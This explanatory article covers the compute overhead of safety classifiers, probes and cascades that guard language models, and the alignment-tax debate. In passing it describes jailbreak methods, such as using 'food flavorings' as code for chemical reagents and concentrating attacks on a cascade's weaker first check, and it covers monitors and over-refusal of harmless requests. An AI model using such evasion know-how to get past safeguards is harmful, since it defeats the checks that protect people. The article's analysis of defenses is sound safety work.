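# Safety overhead in inference and what a model can do at equal cost

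## How a safeguarded model answers a request, and the two arguments about its cost

Safety overhead is the extra computation a developer uses for safety checks while a trained AI model answers requests. Running a trained model is called inference, while training is the earlier process that produces it. Developers run the checks alongside large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, because a model that can explain a chemistry problem might also help someone make a chemical weapon. The checks occupy processors that could have worked on the answer, and they sometimes block harmless questions.

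People disagree about how much the overhead matters. Some argue that a model with safeguards is less capable than an unconstrained model (the same model without the safeguards) that costs the same to run. Others argue that any fixed level of AI performance gets cheaper so quickly that a modest overhead amounts to a short delay.

### From question to answer

Suppose a student asks a chatbot for help with chemistry homework. Software first splits the question into tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. The model and the checks around it work on these tokens.

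The first check can come before the model writes anything. It is usually a classifier, a model that labels text as allowed or not. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes two ways of building one. Traditionally, developers collect thousands of examples labeled safe or unsafe and train a small model to reproduce the labels, without giving it the written policy behind them. In the newer method, they give a reasoning model both the policy and the text, and the model works out in writing how the policy applies. According to Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), the company's classifiers are versions of Claude that it has specially trained or instructed for the job. Several can run at once, each for a different type of harm.

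If the request passes every check, the main model starts to answer. A language model is in effect a very large formula, and its parameters are the numbers in the formula that training has adjusted. The model uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the formula again. Reasoning models generate long working this way before they give the answer.

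The unit for all this arithmetic is the floating-point operation, a single addition or multiplication, and inference compute is the total number of such operations that a request takes. A common rule of thumb is two operations per parameter for each token. (Some models use only part of their parameters on any one token, and then only that part counts.)

By that rule, a larger check adds more computation. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) compares a guard model built on GPT-2, an old language model with about 137 million parameters, with two LlamaGuard models of 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. An imaginary main model with 100 billion parameters would need about 300 trillion operations for a conversation of 1,500 tokens, question and answer together. An 8-billion-parameter classifier that processes the same tokens would add 24 trillion. The overhead rate is the safety overhead divided by the computation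 needed for the answer alone, so here it would be 0.08. Ten such classifiers side by side would raise it to 0.8, while the guard built on GPT-2 would add little more than 0.001. A check that must finish before the user sees anything also adds delay, even if it needs little computation.

Developers also check the answer, which can look innocent without the question. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes attackers who got the model to use "food flavorings" as code for chemical reagents. A classifier that checks only the output can easily miss this. Anthropic therefore replaced its separate input and output classifiers with one that examines both together, which is more accurate but uses more compute.

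To avoid running the compute-heavy classifier on all traffic, the company built a cascade in which a lighter check covers everything and sends only suspicious cases to the heavier one. The lighter check is a probe, a very small classifier that reads the main model's activations, the intermediate numbers the model computes to produce each token. The model has to compute these numbers anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. OpenAI has a similar arrangement for biology and self-harm, where small, fast classifiers pick out the relevant conversations and a reasoning model called Safety Reasoner reviews them.

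Safety checks that write out their reasoning use more computation because of the extra tokens they generate. The guard model in *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) generates a hypothesis that the text is safe, then one that it is unsafe, and then deliberates between the two before giving a verdict. A small model that writes several hundred tokens before each verdict may use more computation than a larger one that gives its label at once.

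When a request is flagged, Anthropic can steer the reply by adding instructions to the system prompt, the standing text that precedes a conversation. In a narrow set of cases, it stops the reply altogether. A developer can also use a fallback, which hands the flagged request to a weaker model instead of refusing it. If the student only wanted help with homework, the flag was a false positive, and the student gets a worse answer or none.

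Some review takes place out of the user's sight. OpenAI runs part of its safety reasoning asynchronously, so the user does not wait for it but the company can still intervene. Anthropic summarises individual interactions and then analyses the summaries for patterns that only show up across an account, such as an automated influence operation. It can respond by warning the user or closing the account. Measuring safety overhead only until the reply appears leaves out the computation this review takes.

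### Three kinds of loss

Safety measures can reduce what the user gets from a model in three ways. Checks use computation, developers withhold some answers, and safety training, which changes the model's weights to make it behave more safely, may weaken it at other tasks.

Strictly speaking, only the computation spent on checks is overhead. A refusal can save computation, since a check that stops a request early avoids generating an answer. Safety training normally leaves the number of parameters unchanged, so each token takes as much computation as before, and any loss shows up in the quality of the answers. *What Is the Alignment Tax?* (Young, 2026) addresses this loss: if aligning a model means constraining its behaviour, the model may lose some capability. Researchers look for such losses with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. GPQA Diamond, for instance, consists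 of doctoral-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics.

Some proposals confine safety work to training, where it could be very costly without adding to the cost of a request. In *AI control on cheap*, Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, imagines people and AI assistants spending several hours evaluating a decision that a system made in a minute. These evaluations serve only as training data, so once in operation, he writes, the system "can immediately act with no additional overhead".

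In practice, the dispute often conflates the three losses. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Jan Leike, who worked on OpenAI's early instruction-following models, uses "performance tax" for any case where an aligned model scores lower than an unaligned one. He proposes measuring this loss by the extra inference compute the aligned model needs to match the unaligned model's score. This conversion is useful for lower scores, but he also counts as a performance tax the restrictions that made DALL·E 2, OpenAI's image generator, harder to use for some legitimate purposes. It is hard to see how the conversion would work there, because a user whose request is refused can't get the picture by paying for more compute.

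Cisco Talos' *The safety penalty*, written for security teams, covers only refusals. The penalty in its title is the time an analyst loses when a model refuses to analyze malware, while an attacker using an unconstrained model loses no time. Anthropic lists compute cost and wrongly refused requests as separate drawbacks of its first classifiers.

The distinction matters partly because a developer can reduce one loss by accepting more of the other. In Anthropic's cascade, the first check uses little compute and can flag many harmless exchanges, because a flag leads to a second, better check rather than straight to a refusal. The company uses more compute on the doubtful cases and refuses fewer people by mistake, a benefit that someone who looked only at compute would miss.

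### The argument from equal cost

In numbered form, the argument against safeguards is this:

1. Safety checks use computation at inference.
2. Computation at inference buys capability.
3. An unconstrained model of equal total cost can spend that computation on the answer.
4. So the unconstrained model is more capable.

Leike makes a similar argument but adds market competition. If all companies start from roughly equal models, he argues, customers who care about some capability have a reason to switch to a competitor whose less aligned model is better at it. In *Can the Safety Tax Be Highly Concentrated?*, Gooen (2026) sets out to answer a related "standard objection" to compute-heavy safety measures, that a lab which pays a large safety tax "gets undercut by one that doesn't".

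Premise 1 is clear from how a request is processed, and both OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledge the overhead. The argument depends mostly on premise 2. Cottier's *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* gives the basic reason to believe it, which is that reasoning models perform better on many tasks the more one spends on running them. The size of the improvement also matters, because if a tenth more computation solved hardly any additional problems, the conclusion would be true but unimportant.

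There is also some disagreement about whether cost and capability belong on one scale. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Three kinds of competitiveness*, separates being as good as rival systems at a task from being as cheap to build or operate. Christiano replied in the comments that one can usually trade performance against cost continuously, so he treats both as a single measure, "competitive with X% overhead". The response was that the exchange rate depends heavily on the contest. In a gradual economic competition, a system twice as intelligent might be worth as much as one at a quarter of the price. In a conflict decided by strategy, the cheaper system might have to be one percent of the price to match the more intelligent one. These figures are only illustrative, but the point matters for premise 4, because "more capable at equal cost" can describe a trivial advantage or a decisive one.

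Premise 3 treats computation as a fixed budget. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) gives the same idea a formal shape, in a model of developers who compete with one another. Each developer *i* has an amount of compute *X*, which it divides between safety and performance:

*X*ᵢ = *X*ₛ,ᵢ + *X*ₚ,ᵢ

Resources that a developer uses for safety are unavailable for performance, and vice versa. The parameter θ sets how strongly higher performance works against safety. When θ is high, the safety tax is large, and when θ is zero or below, the tax is small or absent. The model covers a developer's resources in general, including research, so it supports the reasoning behind premise 3 but doesn't estimate the size of the effect for checks at inference.

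A developer might also use the computation it saves for something other than better answers. GovAI's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* points out that when each copy of a model needs more compute to run, a developer may be able to serve fewer copies at once. Conversely, a developer that switched off its safety checks could serve more customers or lower its prices without improving its answers.

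### The reply from falling costs

The counter-argument has three steps:

1. The safety overhead is a roughly constant fraction of the computation for the answer.
2. The cost of a given capability falls exponentially.
3. So the overhead equals a short delay, and is small beside the movement of the frontier, the best performance that any existing system reaches.

The third step is arithmetic. If the cost of a fixed capability falls by a factor *g* each year, a developer with overhead rate *t* can offer that capability at the old price after log(1 + *t*) / log(*g*) years. As an illustration, if costs halve every year, an overhead of 25% takes a little under four months to offset, and an overhead that doubles the cost takes a year.

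Scott Alexander reasons this way in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, although his subject is regulation and the cost of training, not checks at inference. He starts from a tenfold American lead in compute, which he equates with one or two years, and estimates that safety rules would add 1 or 2 percent to training costs, reducing the lead to about 9.8 times. The inference version relies on a falling price instead of a lead over a rival. Only one side has the lead, but both developers benefit equally from a falling price, so at any given time the unconstrained developer still has the advantage described in the argument from equal cost.

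Cottier also supports premise 2, observing that the cost of running a model at a given level of performance falls quickly. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* agrees that a capability that is expensive at first becomes much cheaper, but warns that the decline might slow.

Premise 1 is more open to question. In *Safety tax functions*, Cotton-Barratt (2024) defines a constant safety tax as a fixed ratio of a developer's investment in safety to its investment in capability, and explains why that ratio might change. Some problems have a solution that remains easy to apply, such as error-correcting codes for noisy signals. Others, such as computer security, require new work each time the technology advances. He thinks the safety tax for a typical technology peaks before settling down.

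If he is right, an overhead that looks small today could grow as models become more dangerous. But it could also shrink. *Alignment can be the 'clean energy' of AI* predicts that early investment will reduce the overhead, as it did for solar power. Gooen suggests reserving costly treatment for the few actions that could end in catastrophe. Spending 100 times as much on one action in a thousand adds about 10 percent to the total.

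*Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, a reply to Alexander, questions whether anyone can isolate the overhead. It argues that Facebook's legal department, about 2,000 of the company's 80,000 employees, slows the business by far more than its 2.5 percent share of the staff. The same might be true of inference checks if they slow releases or take up engineers' time. That burden on the developer could be large, and a count of floating-point operations would not include it.

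## What "equal cost" means and how a safety tax is measured in compute

Safety work delays releases and takes engineers' time, but these burdens don't recur with every request. Leike's *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* separates them from a loss in performance. A development tax is the effort and expense of aligning a model, such as researchers' time, computation and payments to the people who rate its answers. A time-to-deployment tax is the time it takes to turn a pretrained model, which has only learned to predict text, into one aligned enough to release. A performance tax is how much lower the aligned model scores than an unaligned one.

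His figures for development and deployment come from OpenAI's work on GPT-3. He guesses that InstructGPT, the version that follows instructions, cost 5 to 20 percent as much to develop as GPT-3, and that aligning a model ten times larger or smaller would have taken a similar effort. The process took about nine months for GPT-3. It later took about three, because the team could reuse much of its data and code. The more requests a model serves, the less a one-time cost adds to each. If a developer spent $10 million on alignment and served 10 billion requests, the cost would be a tenth of a cent per request. The argument from equal cost is about what a developer pays for each request, so it depends on the performance tax and on the overhead of the checks.

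### Lost points and extra compute

Leike expresses the performance tax as the extra inference compute, in percent, that the aligned model needs to match the unaligned model's score.

One way to use the extra compute is best-of-*n*, in which the model answers the same question *n* times and a person or program picks the best answer. An aligned model that always needs best-of-2 uses twice the compute, so its tax is 100%. Leike's other example is a model that needs best-of-4 on 10% of tasks. It averages 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.3 attempts per task, so its tax is 30%. Leike mistakenly puts it at 4 × 10% = 40%, because he counts all four attempts as extra, although the unaligned model would have made one of them anyway. A reader made the same correction in the comments on *Jan Leike on three kinds of alignment taxes*, a LessWrong post that excerpts the essay. In general, the tax for using best-of-*n*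 on a fraction *p* of tasks is *p*(*n* − 1), plus the compute used to pick the best answer.

More commonly, researchers report the drop in benchmark score. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, define the tax this way:

Δ = Φ(θ_pre) − Φ(θ_safe)

Here Φ is the score on a set of general tests, and θ_pre and θ_safe are the model's parameters before and after safety training.

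On a graph of score against compute, with one curve for each model, this difference is the vertical gap between the curves and the compute tax is the horizontal gap. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) uses "monitorability tax" for both. It found that a small model that reasons for longer can match a larger one that reasons briefly, and that the small model's written reasoning is easier to monitor for misbehaviour. In one place the term means the extra compute that the longer reasoning takes, and in another it means the small loss of capability from using the small model instead of giving the large one the same extra compute.

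The vertical gap is easier to measure, but a point on one benchmark isn't worth the same as a point on another. Suppose a model's score rises by *b* points each time its compute doubles. Regaining *d* lost points then takes 2^(*d*/*b*) times the compute, so

*T* = 100 × (2^(*d*/*b*) − 1)

If doubling compute raises the score on one benchmark by 10 points, a loss of 5 points on it is a compute tax of about 41%. On a benchmark where doubling compute adds only 2 points, the same loss is a tax of about 466%. Averaging the two benchmarks would show a loss of 5 points and hide this difference.

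The exchange rate also changes within a benchmark. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, which ranks AI systems on unfamiliar interactive puzzles, plots the same model at several levels of reasoning, and the curves typically flatten as reasoning time increases. Where a curve is nearly flat, a small loss in score can be very expensive to recover. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* compares two Anthropic models on CursorBench 3.2, a coding test. Claude Opus 5 scored 70% at $8.23 per task, while Claude Fable 5 at its maximum reasoning setting scored half a point higher at $17.32, about twice the cost. These are different models, so the figures don't lie on one curve and give only a rough idea of what a small gain can cost.

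One weakness of the compute tax is that it depends on how the developer uses the extra compute. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize tested one model with two different harnesses. A harness is the software that presents the task to a model and carries information from step to step. Astra scored 62.7% for $26,000 with the standard harness. With a harness that preserved the model's reasoning between requests, it scored 99.9% for $19,000, even at a lower reasoning setting. A compute tax measured with the first harness might be quite wrong for the second.

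### Shares and rates

Developers also express the cost of the checks themselves in two ways that are easy to mix up. Imagine that a developer spends $100 on computation for a batch of requests, of which $20 goes on safety checks. The checks' share of total compute, *s*, is 20/100 = 0.20. The overhead rate, *t*, compares the checks with the answers alone, so it is 20/80 = 0.25. To convert one into the other:

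*t* = *s* / (1 − *s*) and *s* = *t* / (1 + *t*)

The argument from equal cost depends on the rate, which is the compute spent on checks divided by the compute spent on answers. If a developer spends $20 of a $100 budget on checks, the rate is 0.25, because removing the checks would let the developer spend 25% more on answers ($100 instead of $80). When checks take a small share of total compute, the rate is close to that share, but it rises faster as the share grows. Checks that take half of all compute have a rate of 1, and checks that take four-fifths have a rate of 4.

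Anthropic has published figures for safety overhead both as a share of total inference cost and as a rate relative to the cost of the model alone. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that the company's bioweapons classifiers are "close to 5% of total inference costs" in some models. That share is equivalent to a rate of about 5.3%. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), in which Anthropic's researchers tested two classifiers guarding Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reports a rate of 23.7%, equivalent to a share of 19.2%.

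A high tax rate can also add little to the total cost when it applies to a small base. Leike imagines using AI systems for alignment research that would cost 1% as much as developing the next AI system. A 1,000% tax on that research would raise its cost to 11% of the cost of developing the next system.

### Which unconstrained model?

So far the unconstrained model has been the same model without the safeguards, but people use at least three different baselines.

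One baseline for measuring the safety tax is the same weights with the safeguards switched off. Anthropic sells something close to this pair. According to Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5, which is only in limited release, has the same capabilities as Claude Fable 5 but lacks its safety classifiers. When the weights are the same, any difference on a given request comes from the safeguards. On requests that no classifier flags, the answers are equally good, and the safeguarded model only uses extra compute for the checks. It gets the same score with 1 + *t* times the compute, where *t* is the overhead rate, so the compute tax equals *t*.

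Another baseline is the same base model without safety training. Comparing against it measures a change in ability and shows no inference overhead, since each token takes the same computation either way. The result also depends on which training the developer leaves out. Leike notes that pretrained models are hard to use because they "aren't trying to help you", and that most of OpenAI's customers preferred InstructGPT to base models of similar size. A comparison with the pretrained model therefore mixes any loss of ability from safety training with the large benefit of learning to follow instructions. A "helpful-only" model, which is trained to help even with harmful requests, avoids most of this problem. LessWrong's *Alignment Tax* defines the tax relative to "an unaligned alternative", which could mean either model.

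A model may have both kinds of loss, and then they multiply. If safety training means that a model needs 10% more compute to regain its score, and the checks add 25% to whatever the model computes, the total is 1.10 × 1.25 = 1.375 times the original. The combined tax is 37.5%, not 35%. (This assumes that the checks cover every attempt. If they only cover the final answer, the total is a little lower.)

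The last baseline is a rival's product at the same price. Leike observes that Stable Diffusion and Midjourney launched with fewer safety restrictions than DALL·E 2 and were more widely adopted, but he adds that this is only a correlation, since the products differed in several other ways. Customers have good reason to compare products this way, and Leike's claim that a performance tax reduces market share depends on their choices. But the comparison can't show how much of a gap comes from safeguards, because two companies may also have different training data, hardware and profit margins. Isolating inference overhead requires comparing the same weights with the safeguards on and off.

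### Compute, price and waiting time

"Equal cost" is ambiguous too. It can mean the developer's spending on inference, the price the customer pays, or the time the user waits.

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 show how the first two can differ. Anthropic charges $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens for both, so comparing their prices reveals no cost for the classifiers. Amodei says the classifiers cut into the company's margins, so Anthropic absorbs at least some of the cost.

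The price of a single model also depends on how fast it responds. According to Finout, which sells software for tracking cloud costs, Claude Opus 4.8 costs twice as much in fast mode as in standard mode, and GPT-5.5 costs half as much in batch and flex modes as in standard use. Someone who compared a safeguarded model in fast mode with an unconstrained one in standard mode would mistakenly include the extra charge for speed in the safety tax.

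*Constitutional Classifiers* calculates its 23.7% overhead from token prices, so the figure isn't strictly a measure of computation. The researchers took 1,000 Claude.ai exchanges, which averaged about 19,300 input tokens and 607 output tokens, worked out how many tokens each classifier would process, and applied Anthropic's list prices. The classifiers were versions of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model than the Sonnet they guarded, so the result matches the overhead in floating-point operations only if the two models' prices are proportional to the computation they use. The estimate also assumes that the output classifier runs once on the complete answer, not repeatedly as the answer appears.

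Sun and colleagues write that external safety guards "invariably" add delay. This seems too strong, since a check can run alongside the answer or after it. OpenAI leaves waiting time out of its comparison of small and large models, but acknowledges that it may matter to developers choosing between them.

The three meanings can easily disagree about which safeguard is expensive. Suppose that a model without checks answers a question in 10 seconds and the developer charges one cent. The developer is considering three designs, with these invented costs:

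| Design | Extra compute | Extra price | Extra waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large classifier alongside the answer; developer absorbs the cost | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| Small reasoning check before the answer; developer absorbs the cost | 5% | 0% | 40% |
| Medium classifier alongside the answer; developer raises the price | 10% | 20% | 0% |

The large classifier costs the developer the most, but the user would not notice it. The small reasoning check uses very little compute but makes the user wait 14 seconds instead of 10. If an unconstrained model could use those four seconds to think, its advantage at equal waiting time might be much larger than its advantage at equal compute. The medium classifier is the worst choice for a customer on a budget. Only the compute column matters for the argument from equal cost, because that argument concerns the developer's total spending on inference.

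### Zero, negative and undefined taxes

A compute tax of zero means that the safer model reaches the same score with the same compute. LessWrong treats this as the best case because nobody would have a reason to deploy the unaligned model. To show that the tax is zero, researchers have to decide how large a difference in score they will ignore. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) uses a margin of 5 points either way. After one kind of preference training on a model with 4 billion parameters, performance stayed within that margin on an extraction task but fell severely on a routing task. On a benchmark where doubling the compute adds 2 points, however, researchers using a 5-point margin could miss the compute tax of 466% from the earlier example.

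A negative tax means that the safer model needs less compute. In one example from Leike's essay, human raters on average preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, even though GPT-3 had worked examples in its prompt. At two operations per parameter for each token, the smaller model used less than 1% as much compute per token, so the tax on this measure was below −99%. *The case for a negative alignment tax* (2024) makes a similar argument about reinforcement learning from human feedback, the training method behind InstructGPT. Its evidence is that the method made models less toxic and improved their performance, and that leading labs adopted it because they needed it to compete.

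Both examples depend on using a pretrained model as the baseline. They show that training a model to be helpful has a large benefit, but they leave open whether teaching it to refuse dangerous requests has a tax. Leike points out that the raters' preferences don't account for content restrictions. If the baseline is instead a model with its safeguards off, a check that leaves the answers unchanged can't have a negative tax, because it can only add computation.

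The tax is undefined when no amount of compute regains the score. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, show how this can happen when a model keeps trying until an answer passes a verifier, such as a set of tests for a piece of code. If the verifier sometimes accepts wrong answers, more attempts help the model find an answer that passes, but they don't make a passing answer more likely to be right. A weaker model can never catch up with a single attempt by a stronger one if

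P(strong model correct) > P(weak model correct | answer passes)

Suppose 80% of a weaker model's passing answers are right, while a stronger model is right 85% of the time on its first try. The weaker model can't exceed 80%, however many attempts it makes.

To test this, Stroebl and colleagues generated at least 200 answers per task on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. They used the benchmark's original tests as the verifier and a much fuller set to check which passing answers were correct. Several of the weaker models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, even with unlimited attempts. They compared weak models with strong ones, not safer models with less safe ones, but the inequality applies to any pair. It covers only repeated sampling, so a model that fails to catch up by trying again might still catch up by reasoning for longer.

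Safety training could also make repeated attempts less useful by making a model's answers more alike. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) reports that Zephyr's sampled answers all amounted to the same answer on 4.0% of questions, compared with 0.5% for Tulu-3, which had different alignment training. On those questions, best-of-*n* would have almost nothing to choose from. The percentages are small, though, and the difference between the models suggests that developers can avoid much of the problem.

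The compute tax also depends on the verifier. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) finds that wrong answers from stronger models pass fixed checks more often, and that adding more AI judges can make the problem worse if they miss the same errors. It recommends measuring a verifier's error rates again whenever the model changes. A compute tax calculated for last year's model could therefore be out of date even if the verifier is the same.

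Refusals can also make the tax undefined, but only if there are enough of them. If an unconstrained model gets 90 of 100 harmless chemistry questions right and a classifier blocks 5 of those 90, the score falls to 85. With more compute, the safeguarded model might solve 5 of the 10 questions it originally missed and return to 90. The tax would then be finite, even though the 5 blocked questions still go unanswered. If the classifier blocks 12 questions, the highest possible score is 88, so no amount of compute can bring it back to 90.

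## How much computation safety checks use

Published overhead rates for safety checks range from about 1% to about 24%, and nearly all of them come from the companies that run the checks. Of four systems that Anthropic compared, the one that used the least computation was also the hardest to break, so a stronger check doesn't have to use more. The overhead depends mainly on the size of the model the check uses and the number of tokens that model processes.

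### Separate classifiers for the request and the answer

The system that Anthropic published in early 2025 has one classifier for the request and another for the answer. The input classifier reads the whole request and labels it. Users see an answer while the model is still writing it, so the output classifier estimates after each token how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the system cuts the answer off. The output classifier keeps its earlier calculations in memory, so it doesn't have to reprocess the whole answer for each new token.

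*Constitutional Classifiers* reports a 23.7% overhead from running an input classifier and an output classifier. Requests, which can include long documents and earlier messages, made up 97% of the tokens in the sampled exchanges, so the input classifier had far more text to process than the output classifier.

To measure how much protection this compute provided, the researchers generated 10,000 jailbreak attempts, which are prompts designed to get a model to answer despite its safeguards. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone, 86% of them worked, compared with 4.4% when the classifiers were added. Still, when Anthropic invited the public to attack a demonstration version, one participant found within a week a single method that worked on all eight forbidden questions.

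Anthropic had already reduced the overhead once to reach 23.7%. An earlier prototype withstood more than 3,000 hours of attacks by recruited testers, but it used so much compute and refused so many harmless requests that Anthropic doubted it was practical.

### Checking the answer together with the request

Anthropic later replaced the separate input and output classifiers with a single "exchange classifier", which reads the request and then the answer in batches of tokens, with the request still in memory. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports that this change increased the computation used by the checks by about 50%. The old output classifier was a particularly small model, while the exchange classifier used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 for both the request and the answer.

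The extra compute seems to have improved protection. Paid testers found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts on the older pair and 2 in 226,000 attempts on the exchange classifier, a little less than half the rate. A vulnerability counted as serious if it produced detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. The size of the improvement is uncertain because the exchange classifier's rate is based on only two vulnerabilities.

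### Cascades

The cost of a cascade depends on how much traffic reaches its expensive check. Let *c*₁ be the cost of the cheap check and *c*₂ the cost of the expensive one, both as fractions of the computation for the answer. If the cheap check passes on a fraction *p* of the traffic, every request costs *c*₁ and a fraction *p* of them also costs *c*₂, so the overhead rate is

*c* = *c*₁ + *p* × *c*₂

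Suppose the first check uses 2% as much compute as generating the answer, the second uses 20%, and the first passes on a tenth of the traffic to the second. The overhead rate is 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.04, compared with 0.20 for running the second check on everything. If the first check were less selective and passed on half of the traffic, the rate would be 0.12. The cascade saves compute as long as *p*, the share of traffic passed on, is less than 1 − *c*₁/*c*₂, where *c*₁ and *c*₂ are the compute used by the first and second checks. In this example, that limit is 90%.

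In Anthropic's first cascade, the initial check used about a third as much computation as the second check and passed on about 10% of traffic. The formula gives *c*₂/3 + 0.1 × *c*₂, or about 0.43 × *c*₂. The initial check accounted for 77% of the total because it ran on every exchange. Even if it had passed on nothing, the cascade would still have used a third as much computation as running the second check on every exchange, so any further large saving had to come from an initial check that used less computation.

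The checks used 5.4 times less computation than the exchange classifier, but the cascade accounts for only part of the reduction. Anthropic had also moved the more computation-heavy check to a newer model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and made the software around it more efficient. These changes alone reduced computation by a factor of about 3, which leaves a factor of 1.8 for the cascade. The formula predicts a factor of 2.3, but the published inputs are rounded, so an exact match was unlikely.

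A cascade can also miss harmful requests that its heavier check would have caught, a weakness that doesn't appear in measurements of its computation. The heavier check never runs on requests that the lighter check has cleared. If the lighter check flags 95% of harmful requests and the heavier one catches 95% of those, the system catches about 90%. Attackers can lower that share by concentrating on the weaker check.

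In Anthropic's tests, the loss was hard to detect. Testers found five serious vulnerabilities in 569,000 attempts on the cascade, almost the same rate as for the exchange classifier. But they found the cascade's vulnerabilities in less time, and experts outside the paid program eventually found methods that worked on all the forbidden questions.

### Probes

A probe can make the first stage add almost no computation, since the main model computes the activations anyway. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight learned in training, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability of harm. This takes two operations per activation, or 2*Ld* operations per token across *L* layers with *d* activations each.

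*Constitutional Classifiers++* estimates how much computation a safety probe needs on Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model with 27 billion parameters. The model has 46 layers with 4,096 activations in each, so the probe needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many. By the usual rule of two operations per parameter, Gemma needs about 54 billion operations per token, so the probe increases the total by less than a thousandth of one percent.

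In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether such a simple check is much less accurate than an ordinary classifier at detecting requests for information about biological weapons. They trained probes and ordinary classifiers on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them harmful. The test set included kinds of jailbreak that were missing from the training data, as well as prompts from people who had attacked the company's earlier system.

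The best probes performed between a separate classifier that uses 2% as much computation as the main model and one that uses 9%. The researchers estimated that their least computationally demanding probes use 0.1%. They also retrained a copy of only the main model's last layer as a classifier, reusing everything the earlier layers had computed. This classifier uses about 4.25% and performed slightly better than a separate classifier that uses 25%.

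| Check | Illustrative cost, as a share of the main model |
|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.1% |
| Separate classifiers, four sizes | 0.6%, 2%, 9%, 25% |
| Probe on an added question about harm | 3% |
| One retrained layer | 4.25% |

Some of these computation figures are assumed rather than measured, because Anthropic keeps the architecture of its models confidential. The ranking is more trustworthy than the exact figures, since one layer of a large model clearly takes less computation than a whole separate classifier. A more serious limitation is that nobody in the study attacked the probes directly, as the prompts came from people trying to get past a different system.

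In Anthropic's later production-grade system, a probe monitors every exchange and passes about 5.5% of them to a classifier based on Haiku 4.5. The final score is a weighted average of the two checks. Anthropic found that the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes, so the combination is more accurate than either alone. Testers found one serious vulnerability in the system after about 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts. Those tests support the combination but don't show how well a probe would work on its own. The probe also flagged more harmless scientific requests than the classifier did.

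The cascade formula explains most of the reduction in computation. With *c*₁ close to zero and *p* at 5.5%, the cascade uses about 0.055 × *c*₂. That is about one-eighth of the earlier cascade's 0.43 × *c*₂, consistent with the eightfold reduction Anthropic reports.

### What the 3.5 means

The paper gives the "relative compute overhead" of the four systems as 100, 150, 27.8 and 3.5%. These percentages are relative to the overhead of the older pair of classifiers, not to the compute the model needs for its answers. The newest system therefore uses 3.5% as much compute as the older pair. Since the older pair added 23.7% to the model's compute, the newest system adds about 0.8%, which is consistent with the "roughly 1%" in Anthropic's own summary.

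Applying the same conversion to all four systems gives these estimates:

| System | Relative to the older pair | Estimated overhead rate | Serious vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Refusals on live traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 23.7% | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 35.6% | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 27.8 | 6.6% | 0.009 | 0.036% |
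| Probe and classifier | 3.5 | 0.8% | 0.005 | 0.050% |

The overhead rates are approximate because they are calculated as if the older classifier pair had a 23.7% overhead in both papers, although the 2026 version used a smaller output classifier and guarded a different model.

The same check is a larger fraction of compute when the main model is smaller. Anthropic's 1% is for traffic on Claude Opus 4.0, but the company tried the system on traffic from Claude Sonnet 4.5, which belongs to a smaller class of model, so the rate for Sonnet could well be higher. Model size might partly explain why Amodei's figure for the bioweapons classifiers, close to 5% of inference costs in some models, is so much higher than 1%. Some of those models may also have been using older classifiers.

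The trial on Sonnet 4.5 ran from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026 as a shadow deployment, in which the system scores real traffic without acting on the result. The system would have refused 0.05% of requests. Anthropic calls this an 87% drop from the first system, whose classifiers had raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, but that increase came from a sample of 5,000 conversations and wasn't statistically significant. Compared with the 0.073% that the older pair refused on live traffic, the drop is about a third, and both of the intermediate systems refused less.

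### Google DeepMind's probes

Google DeepMind, like Anthropic, has found that probes use little computation. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe the company's work on detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. They point out that using an equally capable model to check every interaction could double the computation, which is an overhead rate of 1. Their best probes, which use the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash, were about as accurate as Flash itself used as a classifier, with less than one ten-thousandth of the computation.

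Their cascade differs slightly from Anthropic's. The probe decides alone when its score is very low or very high, and the system sends only the uncertain cases to Flash. This can outperform Flash alone at about one-fiftieth of the cost. Since the probe costs almost nothing to run, the formula implies that about 2% of the traffic went to Flash, assuming those requests were of ordinary length. The paper also reports that sending 8% to Flash produced fewer errors than either check alone, though with wide error bars. That setting should cost about a twelfth as much as running Flash on everything.

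These comparisons come from test datasets. The results informed Google's decision to use misuse probes in the public versions of Gemini, where they now run, but don't establish how much computation the probes add on live traffic.

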